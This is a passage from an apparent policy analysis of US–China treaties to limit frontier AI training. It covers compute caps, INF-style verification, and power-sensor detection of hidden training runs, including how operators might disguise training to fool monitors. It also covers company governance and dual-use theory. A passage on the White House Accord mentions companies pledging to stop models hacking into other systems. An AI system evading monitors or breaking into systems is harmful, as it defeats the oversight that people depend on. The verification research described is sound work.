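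Each revision also requires a new negotiation. A side that has just built data centres for runs of one size will be reluctant to ban runs of that size. The MIRI draft tries to keep this manageable by giving the decision to a small council led by the United States and China. An automatic cut that applies unless both object would also help, because the limit would then tighten even if talks stalled. The INF Treaty never faced this problem because it banned all the missiles it covered, so efficiency gains could not weaken its limit.

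The cap also cannot keep falling forever. If it is cut threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ reaches 10²² in a little over four years, and half a million dollars' worth of chips can complete a run of that size in 18 days. Below that level, the limit would apply to so many owners of ordinary equipment that a treaty between two governments could hardly enforce it. A revised cap on compute may remain workable for several years, or perhaps only two under the faster estimates.

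### Limiting what developers do

Some agreements set rules for an activity instead of limiting a quantity. The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but didn't limit how many warheads a country could own. Washington and Beijing have so far taken the same approach to AI, agreeing that people should decide on nuclear use and stay involved in other military decisions.

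For frontier AI, the obvious candidate is automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains why a limit on quantities might miss it. If AI researchers could improve algorithms fast enough to feed their own improvement, capability could rise rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, and every exchange rate in the table above would be out of date within months. A ban on automated research would address the danger directly and need no exchange rate. Scher and colleagues include limits on research for a similar reason, since a cap on training alone would leave developers free to improve the algorithms.

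Defining where the activity begins is difficult. An engineer who lets a model correct her code is using AI to build AI, and no company would give that up. A laboratory where models choose the experiments, run them and train their successors without human direction is clearly over the line. Many cases fall between these two, and negotiators who tried to draw a line among them would soon have to decide what share of the work people must do, which is again a quantity. The phrase "explosion in the atmosphere" was much easier to apply. Research on algorithms also leaves fewer traces than a large training run.

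How much a treaty needs this kind of limit depends on whether big advances in algorithms require big experiments, which is still unsettled. If they do, a cap on compute already restrains automated research, because the AIs doing the research couldn't test their best ideas. If they don't, the cap could fail when it mattered most. A negotiator who can't tell which is true has good reason to ask for both a compute cap and a ban on activities, and to write the ban around the extreme case of research with no person directing it, where the two sides are least likely to disagree about what the words mean.

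## Could each side check that the other complied?

A cap on training runs or chips would reassure Washington and Beijing only if each could check that the other was complying. Arms negotiators call this verification. The INF Treaty is a natural benchmark because its inspections were unusually strict.

### How inspectors checked the INF Treaty

The treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* required each side to declare every missile, launcher and support structure it had on 1 November 1987, with locations, and to update the figures every six months. Each side also had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and report each transfer within 48 hours of its completion. Analysts with satellite pictures and inspectors on the ground then looked for anything that did not match these reports.

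| Method | How it worked | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Each side watched from space, and neither could interfere or hide things from view | Bases, construction, launchers in the open | Anything under a roof |
| Baseline inspections | Inspectors counted missiles at declared sites, except factories, in the first 90 days | False figures in the lists | Missiles at undeclared sites |
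| Elimination inspections | Inspectors watched crews destroy the missiles | Fake or partial destruction | Missiles missing from the lists |
| Close-out inspections | Inspectors visited bases within 60 days of their closing | A base still in use | A replacement base elsewhere |
| Short-notice inspections | Up to 20 a year at first, later 15 and then 10, at current and former sites | Missiles returning to an old base | A new, secret base |
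| Permanent monitors | Up to 30 resident inspectors outside one plant on each side | Banned missiles leaving that plant | Production at another plant |

The short-notice visits added up to 185 for each side over 13 years. The American inspection agency made 452 visits of all kinds and escorted 270 foreign teams at American sites, according to its own count, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

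The permanent monitors watched the Votkinsk plant, in a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile. The two missiles had nearly identical first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives the length of the second stage as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25. The inspectors were therefore looking for a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister. They weighed and measured railway wagons leaving the plant and took images through the wagons' walls, but they could not enter the plant itself. Soviet inspectors had similar rights outside a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

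The Americans could also have eight canisters opened each year. A few random checks can deter a good deal of cheating. Suppose Votkinsk had hidden SS-20s in eight of the 80 missile canisters it shipped each year. By opening eight at random, the Americans would have had a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one SS-20 in the first year and an 83 per cent chance over two years.

Satellites did some of the checking at the SS-25's bases. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at one base within six hours and leave the launchers on view until twelve hours after the request. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that inspectors could also use to tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off.

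These inspections could not take place at a site that had never been on the lists, so satellites and spies had to find any SS-20s hidden there. The two governments could accept this partly because the treaty banned the missiles completely, so a single SS-20 anywhere would prove a violation. A hidden force also needs crews, launchers and practice, and it gets less reliable if nobody dares to test it.

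The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001. Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States judged to have a banned range. American intelligence identified it despite Russian efforts to "obfuscate the nature of the program", as an official report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) put it. Finding the missile neither made Russia give it up nor saved the treaty. A government that detects cheating still needs a way to respond to it.

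### Declaring the chips

For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that declared computing matches its owner's claims and that there is no large-scale undeclared computing. The working paper covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, roughly what a frontier model needs.

Each country would begin, as in 1987, by declaring its AI chips and the data centres that house them. The other side could compare the declaration with supply records, because very few companies can make the parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at those sites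 could record each new chip and follow it to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply chain, though no such system is running between the United States and China. They leave open how each country would check the other's domestic enforcement. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories.

Chips already sold are the weak point in verification. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A government planning to cheat would do best to gather its secret chips through intermediaries before the declaration.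 It could also report working chips as broken, so Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction.

Tracing owners is also easier than finding machines. Epoch AI located only 15 per cent of the chips in its search for large data centres, although it used public information and concentrated on the biggest sites.

### Finding the data centres nobody declared

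Somebody still has to look for hidden sites, and the heat from large ones makes them easier to find. A site with 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draws about 10 megawatts. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so it would look unusual from above. A computer program that searched satellite pictures for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts in its test sample but none below.

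Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. The following figures show how long a hidden site would take to complete a forbidden training run if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for an H100.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, power use like a town's | 7 hours | 29 days |
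| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A loose limit is therefore much easier to verify than a strict one. To break a limit of 10²⁶ within a year, a cheater needs a site big enough for satellites to pick out. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴, which a thousand chips in an ordinary building can break in a month. Anyone who fears loss of control has reason to want the strict limit. And because algorithms keep improving, even the loose limit would have to come down over time, towards levels that a cheater could break at a site too small for satellites to pick out.

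Electricity records are of limited help in checking compliance. Data centres, unlike offices, draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency sites, some using up to 500 megawatts. A local utility would notice a 10-megawatt load but could not tell from the load alone what it was for. The utility may also belong to the government that is cheating.

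All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 chips, or even of 100,000, though one that big would be hard to hide. They add that the 10,000-chip figure rests on one open study, and that intelligence agencies may see more than outside researchers can. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting secret state projects, because even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through a traceable supplier at some point.

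### Telling what a chip is doing

A verifier who has found every data centre must still tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Missile inspectors had finished the hard part once they had identified the object.

A verifier could get evidence from security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, or sensors outside the chips that measure their power use. According to Baker and colleagues, built-in features would provide the most evidence, but every party would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and China would have reason to doubt features designed in California. They say engineers could add taps and sensors to existing chips, but both sides would have to vet the devices, and much of the analysis they require has not been developed. The verifier could also rerun samples of the declared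 work on a trusted computer and check whether the results match. This is similar to opening a random canister, but the verifier must also account for the rest of the chip's time.

Experiments with sensors have progressed quickly in 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. On models it had not seen before, their classifier distinguished between training, the use of finished models and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, an improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips already produce, and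 tested them on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised.

These classifiers learn from examples, so an unfamiliar disguise can defeat them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites a case in which detection fell to 43 per cent. Kimpson instead recorded a chip's current during permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different, using no examples of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

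The result depends on an honest recording at the start. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording "permitted" work, the monitor may learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign of a fault. A verifier can test the monitor with a known training job, but Kimpson found that this does not always expose the problem. He also used only one chip, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands, and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He did not test an operator who kept adjusting its disguise to beat the monitor.

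False alarms matter too, because a false accusation could wreck an agreement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five kinds of non-training work with power use patterns that resembled training, and all five scored as training. Power records alone can justify a closer look, but they can't prove that anyone trained a model.

Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who live at a data centre need fewer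 advanced sensors.

A rule that a data centre must have no power is easy for inspectors to check with existing methods. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this rule as a last resort. It resembles the INF Treaty's total ban, under which inspectors didn't have to judge what a missile was for. It also gives up more than any other rule would, because the chips stop doing their useful work as well.

### What the nuclear record suggests

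Baker (2023) made the first detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He examined three types of agreement. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons rely on declarations of nuclear material and on international inspectors. American-Soviet treaties limiting weapons relied on satellites, and later also on declarations and inspections. Bans on nuclear tests rely on sensors, including a worldwide network of 300 stations that detect explosions and sample the air.

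The strongest system of each type has had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. In Iraq, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that the government had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at others. That failure led governments to strengthen inspections considerably. This record would not include any cheating that nobody discovered.

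Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training on thousands of specialised chips could be reduced to levels that governments once managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check the hardware without exposing what runs on it. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with the legal powers to expand it quickly when they wanted to. He estimated that the direct costs of inspection would be similar to those of nuclear inspections or lower, but noted that governments cared less about AI risks than about nuclear ones and so would probably not accept costs as high.

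Later work has mostly spelled out Baker's conditions in more detail and shown that they are far from being met. Baker led the 2025 study of methods that are promising but can still be evaded. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused mostly on monitoring known chips and less on finding hidden ones, which is uncomfortably close to the mistake in Iraq.

*Trust but Quantify*, a study from Uppsala University by Wan, Miars and colleagues, adds some evidence about politics. It scores 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification provisions were, using factors such as the number of methods, how intrusive inspections could be and whether states could refuse a visit. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, and the INF Treaty scored 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, although the weapons it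 bans are among the most dangerous. Agreements on more dangerous weapons averaged only about 14 points more than the others.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest, because the researchers chose the weights. The scores also measure what an agreement provides for, not whether it catches violators. The Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35 even though it gives inspectors free access to any station at any time. The researchers' explanation of the pattern is still plausible. They argue that Washington and Moscow accepted strict inspections because each had the same reason to demand them and was equally able to insist on them. For AI, they expect lighter measures, such as reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events.

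If that is right, the arming track makes verification harder, because the two-year US lead it aims for would end the symmetry that made strict inspection acceptable to both sides.

### Are training runs easier to hide than missiles?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It adds that the inputs have many other uses and that the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous, because whoever continues while the others pause may inherit the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* concludes from this that the history of arms control is an inadequate model. Anthropic is slightly less pessimistic. It says verification is not necessarily impossible in principle and cites the INF Treaty as a precedent, but it thinks such systems took decades to build and that AI leaves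 less time.

The comparison with silos is a little unfair. A missile in a silo is about the easiest weapon to find, because it never moves. The INF Treaty dealt with mobile missiles, which crews could drive into the woods. Nobody can do that with 10,000 chips and their cooling plant. Anthropic is right about the run itself, which leaves no mark on the building, and about smaller sites. For the largest runs, though, finding the site is easier than learning what happens inside it.

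The remark about decades is also partly right. The United States set up its inspection agency in January 1988, and the agency's first team reached Votkinsk less than six months later. But its staff could rely on satellites and negotiating habits that went back to the 1960s, and they were measuring objects that engineers on both sides already understood.

The point about incentives is harder to answer. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of detection is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are both 10, a chance of detection above 50 per cent is enough to deter. If the gain is 90 and the loss still 10, the chance must be above 90 per cent. A dozen hidden SS-20s would have gained Moscow little, because each side had thousands of other warheads. If one hidden training run could bring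 a lasting lead, the AI verifier would need to be much more certain of detecting cheating than the INF inspectors were. It would also need to detect it much faster, because it could not stop the run once the developer had finished and copied the model.

Koonin goes further than Anthropic. He considers nuclear weapons the easiest to detect, biological weapons harder and AI the hardest. Someone preparing biological weapons may have to order suspicious DNA, run large trials or vaccinate the home population. He argues that AI development has no equivalent. The chips are on sale, the methods are published, and nothing outside a data centre shows what its computers are doing. He also expects open societies to comply visibly while authoritarian ones treat compliance as optional.

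He is mostly right about what can be seen from outside. But Gargiulo and Kulp showed, for a range of programs, that a sensor on the chip can distinguish training from other work, so his claim depends on access to the chip. He also leaves out the supply chain. A would-be cheater can download the methods but has to get advanced chips from a handful of factories, which are at least as tight a bottleneck as the DNA suppliers he mentions. His worry about closed societies has some force, but the Soviet Union was one, and under a treaty it badly wanted, it let American inspectors live outside a missile plant in a city normally closed to foreigners.

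### Inspection also exposes secrets

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse inspectors, because access that shows a rival it is complying can also show where it is weak. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. If the least access that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even if both want one.

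Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks. To check whether a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor may ask how many chips there are, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, which data centres do military work and how a leading company runs its most valuable process. This problem gets worse as analysis improves, because an AI system may later extract more from the stored records than anyone expected when the two sides agreed to share them.

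So the host restricts access, which leaves the other side in doubt. That doubt strengthens those on the other side who want more intrusive inspections, and this alarms the host again. Something similar happened in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers reflected judgements about how much doubt and how much spying a government could accept, which no measurement could have settled. The two sides never agreed on a number, though they had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

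The INF negotiators designed inspections to check one thing and reveal little else. The monitors at Votkinsk could measure what came out of the plant but not see how it worked, and a neutron count could tell two missiles apart without revealing how the warheads were built. Daley wants the same for AI and calls it "filterability". The inspected country should be able to check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown ways to limit leaks in six narrow tasks, but he calls it conjecture whether they would hold against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that confidential methods will work, given enough research. Nobody has yet tried one in a rival's data centre, and neither government seems likely to stake its security on one soon.

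Daley also concedes that a country expecting a lasting lead has little reason to accept any monitoring. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead will last.

### The treaty without inspectors

The ban on biological weapons shows the risk of agreeing on limits without a way to check compliance. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

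After signing, the Soviet Union enlarged its programme. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines and did make some. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people at sites across the country.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted the military origin of the outbreak in 1992. Scientists who visited the city afterwards found that most of the victims had lived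 or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

A superpower had thus broken a disarmament treaty on a huge scale for most of two decades while taking part in other arms talks. The West learned of it mainly through an accident and a defector. There were no inspections, so we can learn little from this case about whether they would have worked. Later attempts to add them ran into disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, some of which would also arise in AI negotiations.

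Being deceived harmed the United States less than it might have, because Nixon had given up weapons that the country had little military use for, and nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that held back on frontier AI while its rival secretly continued might not be as well protected.

### Nearer to missiles or to germs?

As Daley summarises, Vaynman and fellow scholar Tristan Volpe compare technologies by asking how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile in a silo has one purpose and is separate from the civilian economy. A fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, and it may stand in a factory full of legitimate commercial secrets.

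Frontier AI resembles the first case in its equipment and the second in how that equipment is used. The largest training sites are rare and expensive, give off a lot of heat and depend on a few suppliers, so a verifier has a fair chance of finding them. The activity inside is harder to check, as with fermentation, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. A state that wanted to cheat would probably hide the work in a declared commercial data centre if it could, rather than build a secret site, much as Biopreparat hid weapons research among vaccine work.

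At present, an agreement limited to the largest training runs looks closer to the missile case, provided that inspectors can enter the data centers and the monitoring devices survive tests by people trying hard to fool them. One with a low compute ceiling looks closer to the biological case, because someone could break it with a thousand chips without attracting attention. Each year, better algorithms move AI closer to the biological case by reducing the computing a dangerous model needs. An INF inspector in 1988 could expect a banned missile to still need a launcher of about the same size in 2001, but an AI inspector could not count on a dangerous model still needing a noticeable building.

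## What changes when companies build it and everyone uses it?

Private companies built NATO's missiles too. Martin Marietta made the Pershing II, and General Dynamics developed the cruise missile. But the US government commissioned these weapons and was the only customer. When it agreed to scrap them, the manufacturers had no veto, and civilian institutions such as hospitals and banks did not depend on the missiles.

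OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors decide for themselves which models to build. They answer to investors and millions of customers, of which the armed forces are one. A government that traded away frontier AI would be giving up something that these companies own and much of its economy uses.

### What a limit would cost

Epoch AI counted about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each cost as much as an H100 did in 2025, roughly $31,000, their owners have spent over $600 billion on chips, not counting buildings or electricity. Under a cap on training, the chips would still be useful for running existing models, but companies bought many of them expecting to train and sell better ones.

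The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for technology companies, claims that overriding the states' AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure is a poor forecast because it rests on the association's own assumptions, but it does indicate the argument a treaty would face in Congress, since a cap on the models themselves would look far more expensive than a set of state laws.

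The earlier payoff table valued a deal at 10 and an armed standoff at 4. NATO could ignore losses to the civilian economy because its deal caused none. With AI, any economic loss from a deal must be subtracted from the 10. If the loss is greater than 6, the standoff is better than the deal, and there is no reason to negotiate. People who expect great benefits from the next models and see little danger in them may sincerely believe the loss is that large.

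### A build-up without a decision

In December 1979 NATO's ministers decided how many missiles to deploy and set 1983 as the starting year. They could have cancelled the plan at any point before then, and Moscow knew it. No comparable decision lies behind the American AI build-up. Companies train the next model because customers want it and competitors are training theirs. A president can speed this up with cheap land, quick permits and military contracts, but he can't gain leverage by offering to hold it back, because it is already under way and he isn't able to stop it.

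Companies can also propose to slow down when the president doesn't want them to. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down for safety, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes what followed. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Chinese state media treated the appeal as a response to Chinese competition, a reading that had some basis, since Amodei had also written of slowing China down and widening the American lead. *China Daily* wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Anyone in Beijing trying to judge American intentions that week got conflicting signals from the president and the people who build the models.

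Voters also have some control. In the November 2026 elections they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). China could wait for voters to slow the build-up, as the Soviet Union once waited for protests to stop NATO from deploying missiles.

Private ownership weakens the hedge as bargaining leverage much more than as insurance. If talks fail, the United States still has its companies' models, most of which taxpayers did not pay for.

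### Who can promise what the companies will do?

To keep a promise to China about AI, the US government would have to make American companies comply with it. The INF Treaty needed only orders to the armed forces and the consent of the Senate, which approved it by 93 votes to 5. An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds majority and then, almost certainly, a law that binds private developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, so a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

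An agreement among the companies themselves would be quicker, but competition law is an obstacle. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that by agreeing to slow down, the companies illegally reduced what subscribers get for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

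The plaintiffs still have to prove that public expressions of support amount to an agreement. But Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. The government was wary. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, published in April, that his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration among AI companies every day.

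Competition law doesn't prevent a treaty, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its competitors. It mostly means that the government has to set the limits. But it does rule out a useful shortcut, in which Washington quietly asks its leading companies to hold back together for six months as a gesture to Beijing. Each company would want legal protection first, and arranging that would take time and make the request public.

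Lobbying is an obstacle, but the industry loses more often than its reputation suggests. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA, a tech trade group, had asked him to veto. The industry has benefited more from inaction, since Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI.

### The White House Accord and the states

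The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows roughly how far Washington can currently commit its companies. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

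These are sensible precautions, and some were overdue after that summer's break-ins. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

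Washington could not guarantee to Beijing that every American developer would keep even these promises. A company could leave the accord and drop its audits without breaking any law, and companies other than the six signatories never made the promises. The accord also doesn't limit how large a model anyone may train, which is the main subject of most of the proposed treaties.

State legislatures have gone further, with recent laws that make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits, and California has created a process for approving auditors. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills in 2025, though most AI laws have little to do with frontier models.

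Meanwhile the federal government has spent much of its effort trying to remove state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts, beginning with a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. States can't fill the gap in diplomacy either, because the US Constitution forbids them to make treaties. Their laws are still evidence that American legislators can impose duties on frontier developers when they want to.

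The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover risk management, outside audits and incident reporting for developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In November one of its sponsors proposed that stricter state laws should remain in force. Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a debate in December a Republican legislator from Utah, a technology lobbyist and a privacy campaigner agreed that AI needed more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it. Even if the bill passes, the United States would need another law before it could promise China a limit on training.

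### Beijing's stronger grip

The Chinese government can make its companies comply much faster. It requires developers to register many AI services and submit them to a security assessment before offering them to the public. In November 2020 it halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was to begin, and the next year it fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. More recently it made companies ask permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

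The US government's tools are slower or more specialised. It can deny chips, as it does to China, or withhold government contracts. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their largest training runs. But that law exists mainly to increase production for national defence, so using it to restrict production would be awkward and would probably bring a court challenge within days.

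Beijing's control has limits. Chinese companies have smuggled chips and rented them abroad, and local governments compete to attract AI businesses. Still, if China and the United States agreed on a ceiling, Beijing could probably order its developers to observe it long before Washington could order its own.

China's promise wouldn't necessarily be worth more. A government that can order its companies to obey a treaty can also order them to break it secretly, and their staff would be taking a serious risk by telling anyone. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to a treaty rests partly on this asymmetry. American companies are harder to bind, but also harder to enlist in secret violations, because shareholders, rivals, journalists and former employees watch them. In an agreement, Beijing would reasonably worry that Washington couldn't make its companies comply, while Washington would worry that Beijing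 didn't intend to keep its word.

### What makes a dual-use technology hard to control

Almost every technology with a military use also has a civilian one, but governments have managed to limit only some of them. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains why with two variables that Daley also uses, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on size and appearance, whether the two versions follow the same path of development, where their owners put them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A technology is highly integrated if it is cheap and has many uses, and niche if it is costly and has few.

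The parties need more inspection when a technology has low distinguishability. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, since a visitor who comes to check one thing will see others. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination the "dead zone", where the parties need close inspection but can't risk permitting it.

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Highly integrated? | Result |
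|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, to 1970 | No | No | Talks on a freeze failed |
| Long-range rockets, after 1970 | Yes | No | SALT and later treaties |
| Missiles under the INF Treaty | Yes | In the armed forces | Strict inspections, ending after a set period |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Treaty with strict inspections |
| Chemicals | No | In industry, but not in the armed forces | Treaty with strict inspections |
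| Space technology, after 1970 | No | Yes | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
| AI | No | Yes | Vaynman and Volpe expect no effective limits |

They tested the theory on 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and found strong support in 23. They coded the cases themselves, and some of the supporting ones were easy for the theory to explain. For example, they count the absence of treaties on motor vehicles as strong support, though it is hard to see why governments would have wanted such treaties.

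The two histories of rockets and space are more persuasive. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads on the same rockets from the same sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and the missiles had moved into silos. American analysts could tell them apart from above, so SALT did not require inspectors. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe find that the change in the rockets explains much of the difference.

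A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During the 1970s, both civilian companies and armed forces came to depend on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much. Sceptics make nearly the same argument about AI today.

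### Are AI's uses inseparable?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), an AI-assisted working paper, lists "dual-use inseparability" among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. For models, this is mostly right. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that an army could adapt to triage battlefield casualties. The conversion would need some new data and testing but no new factory.

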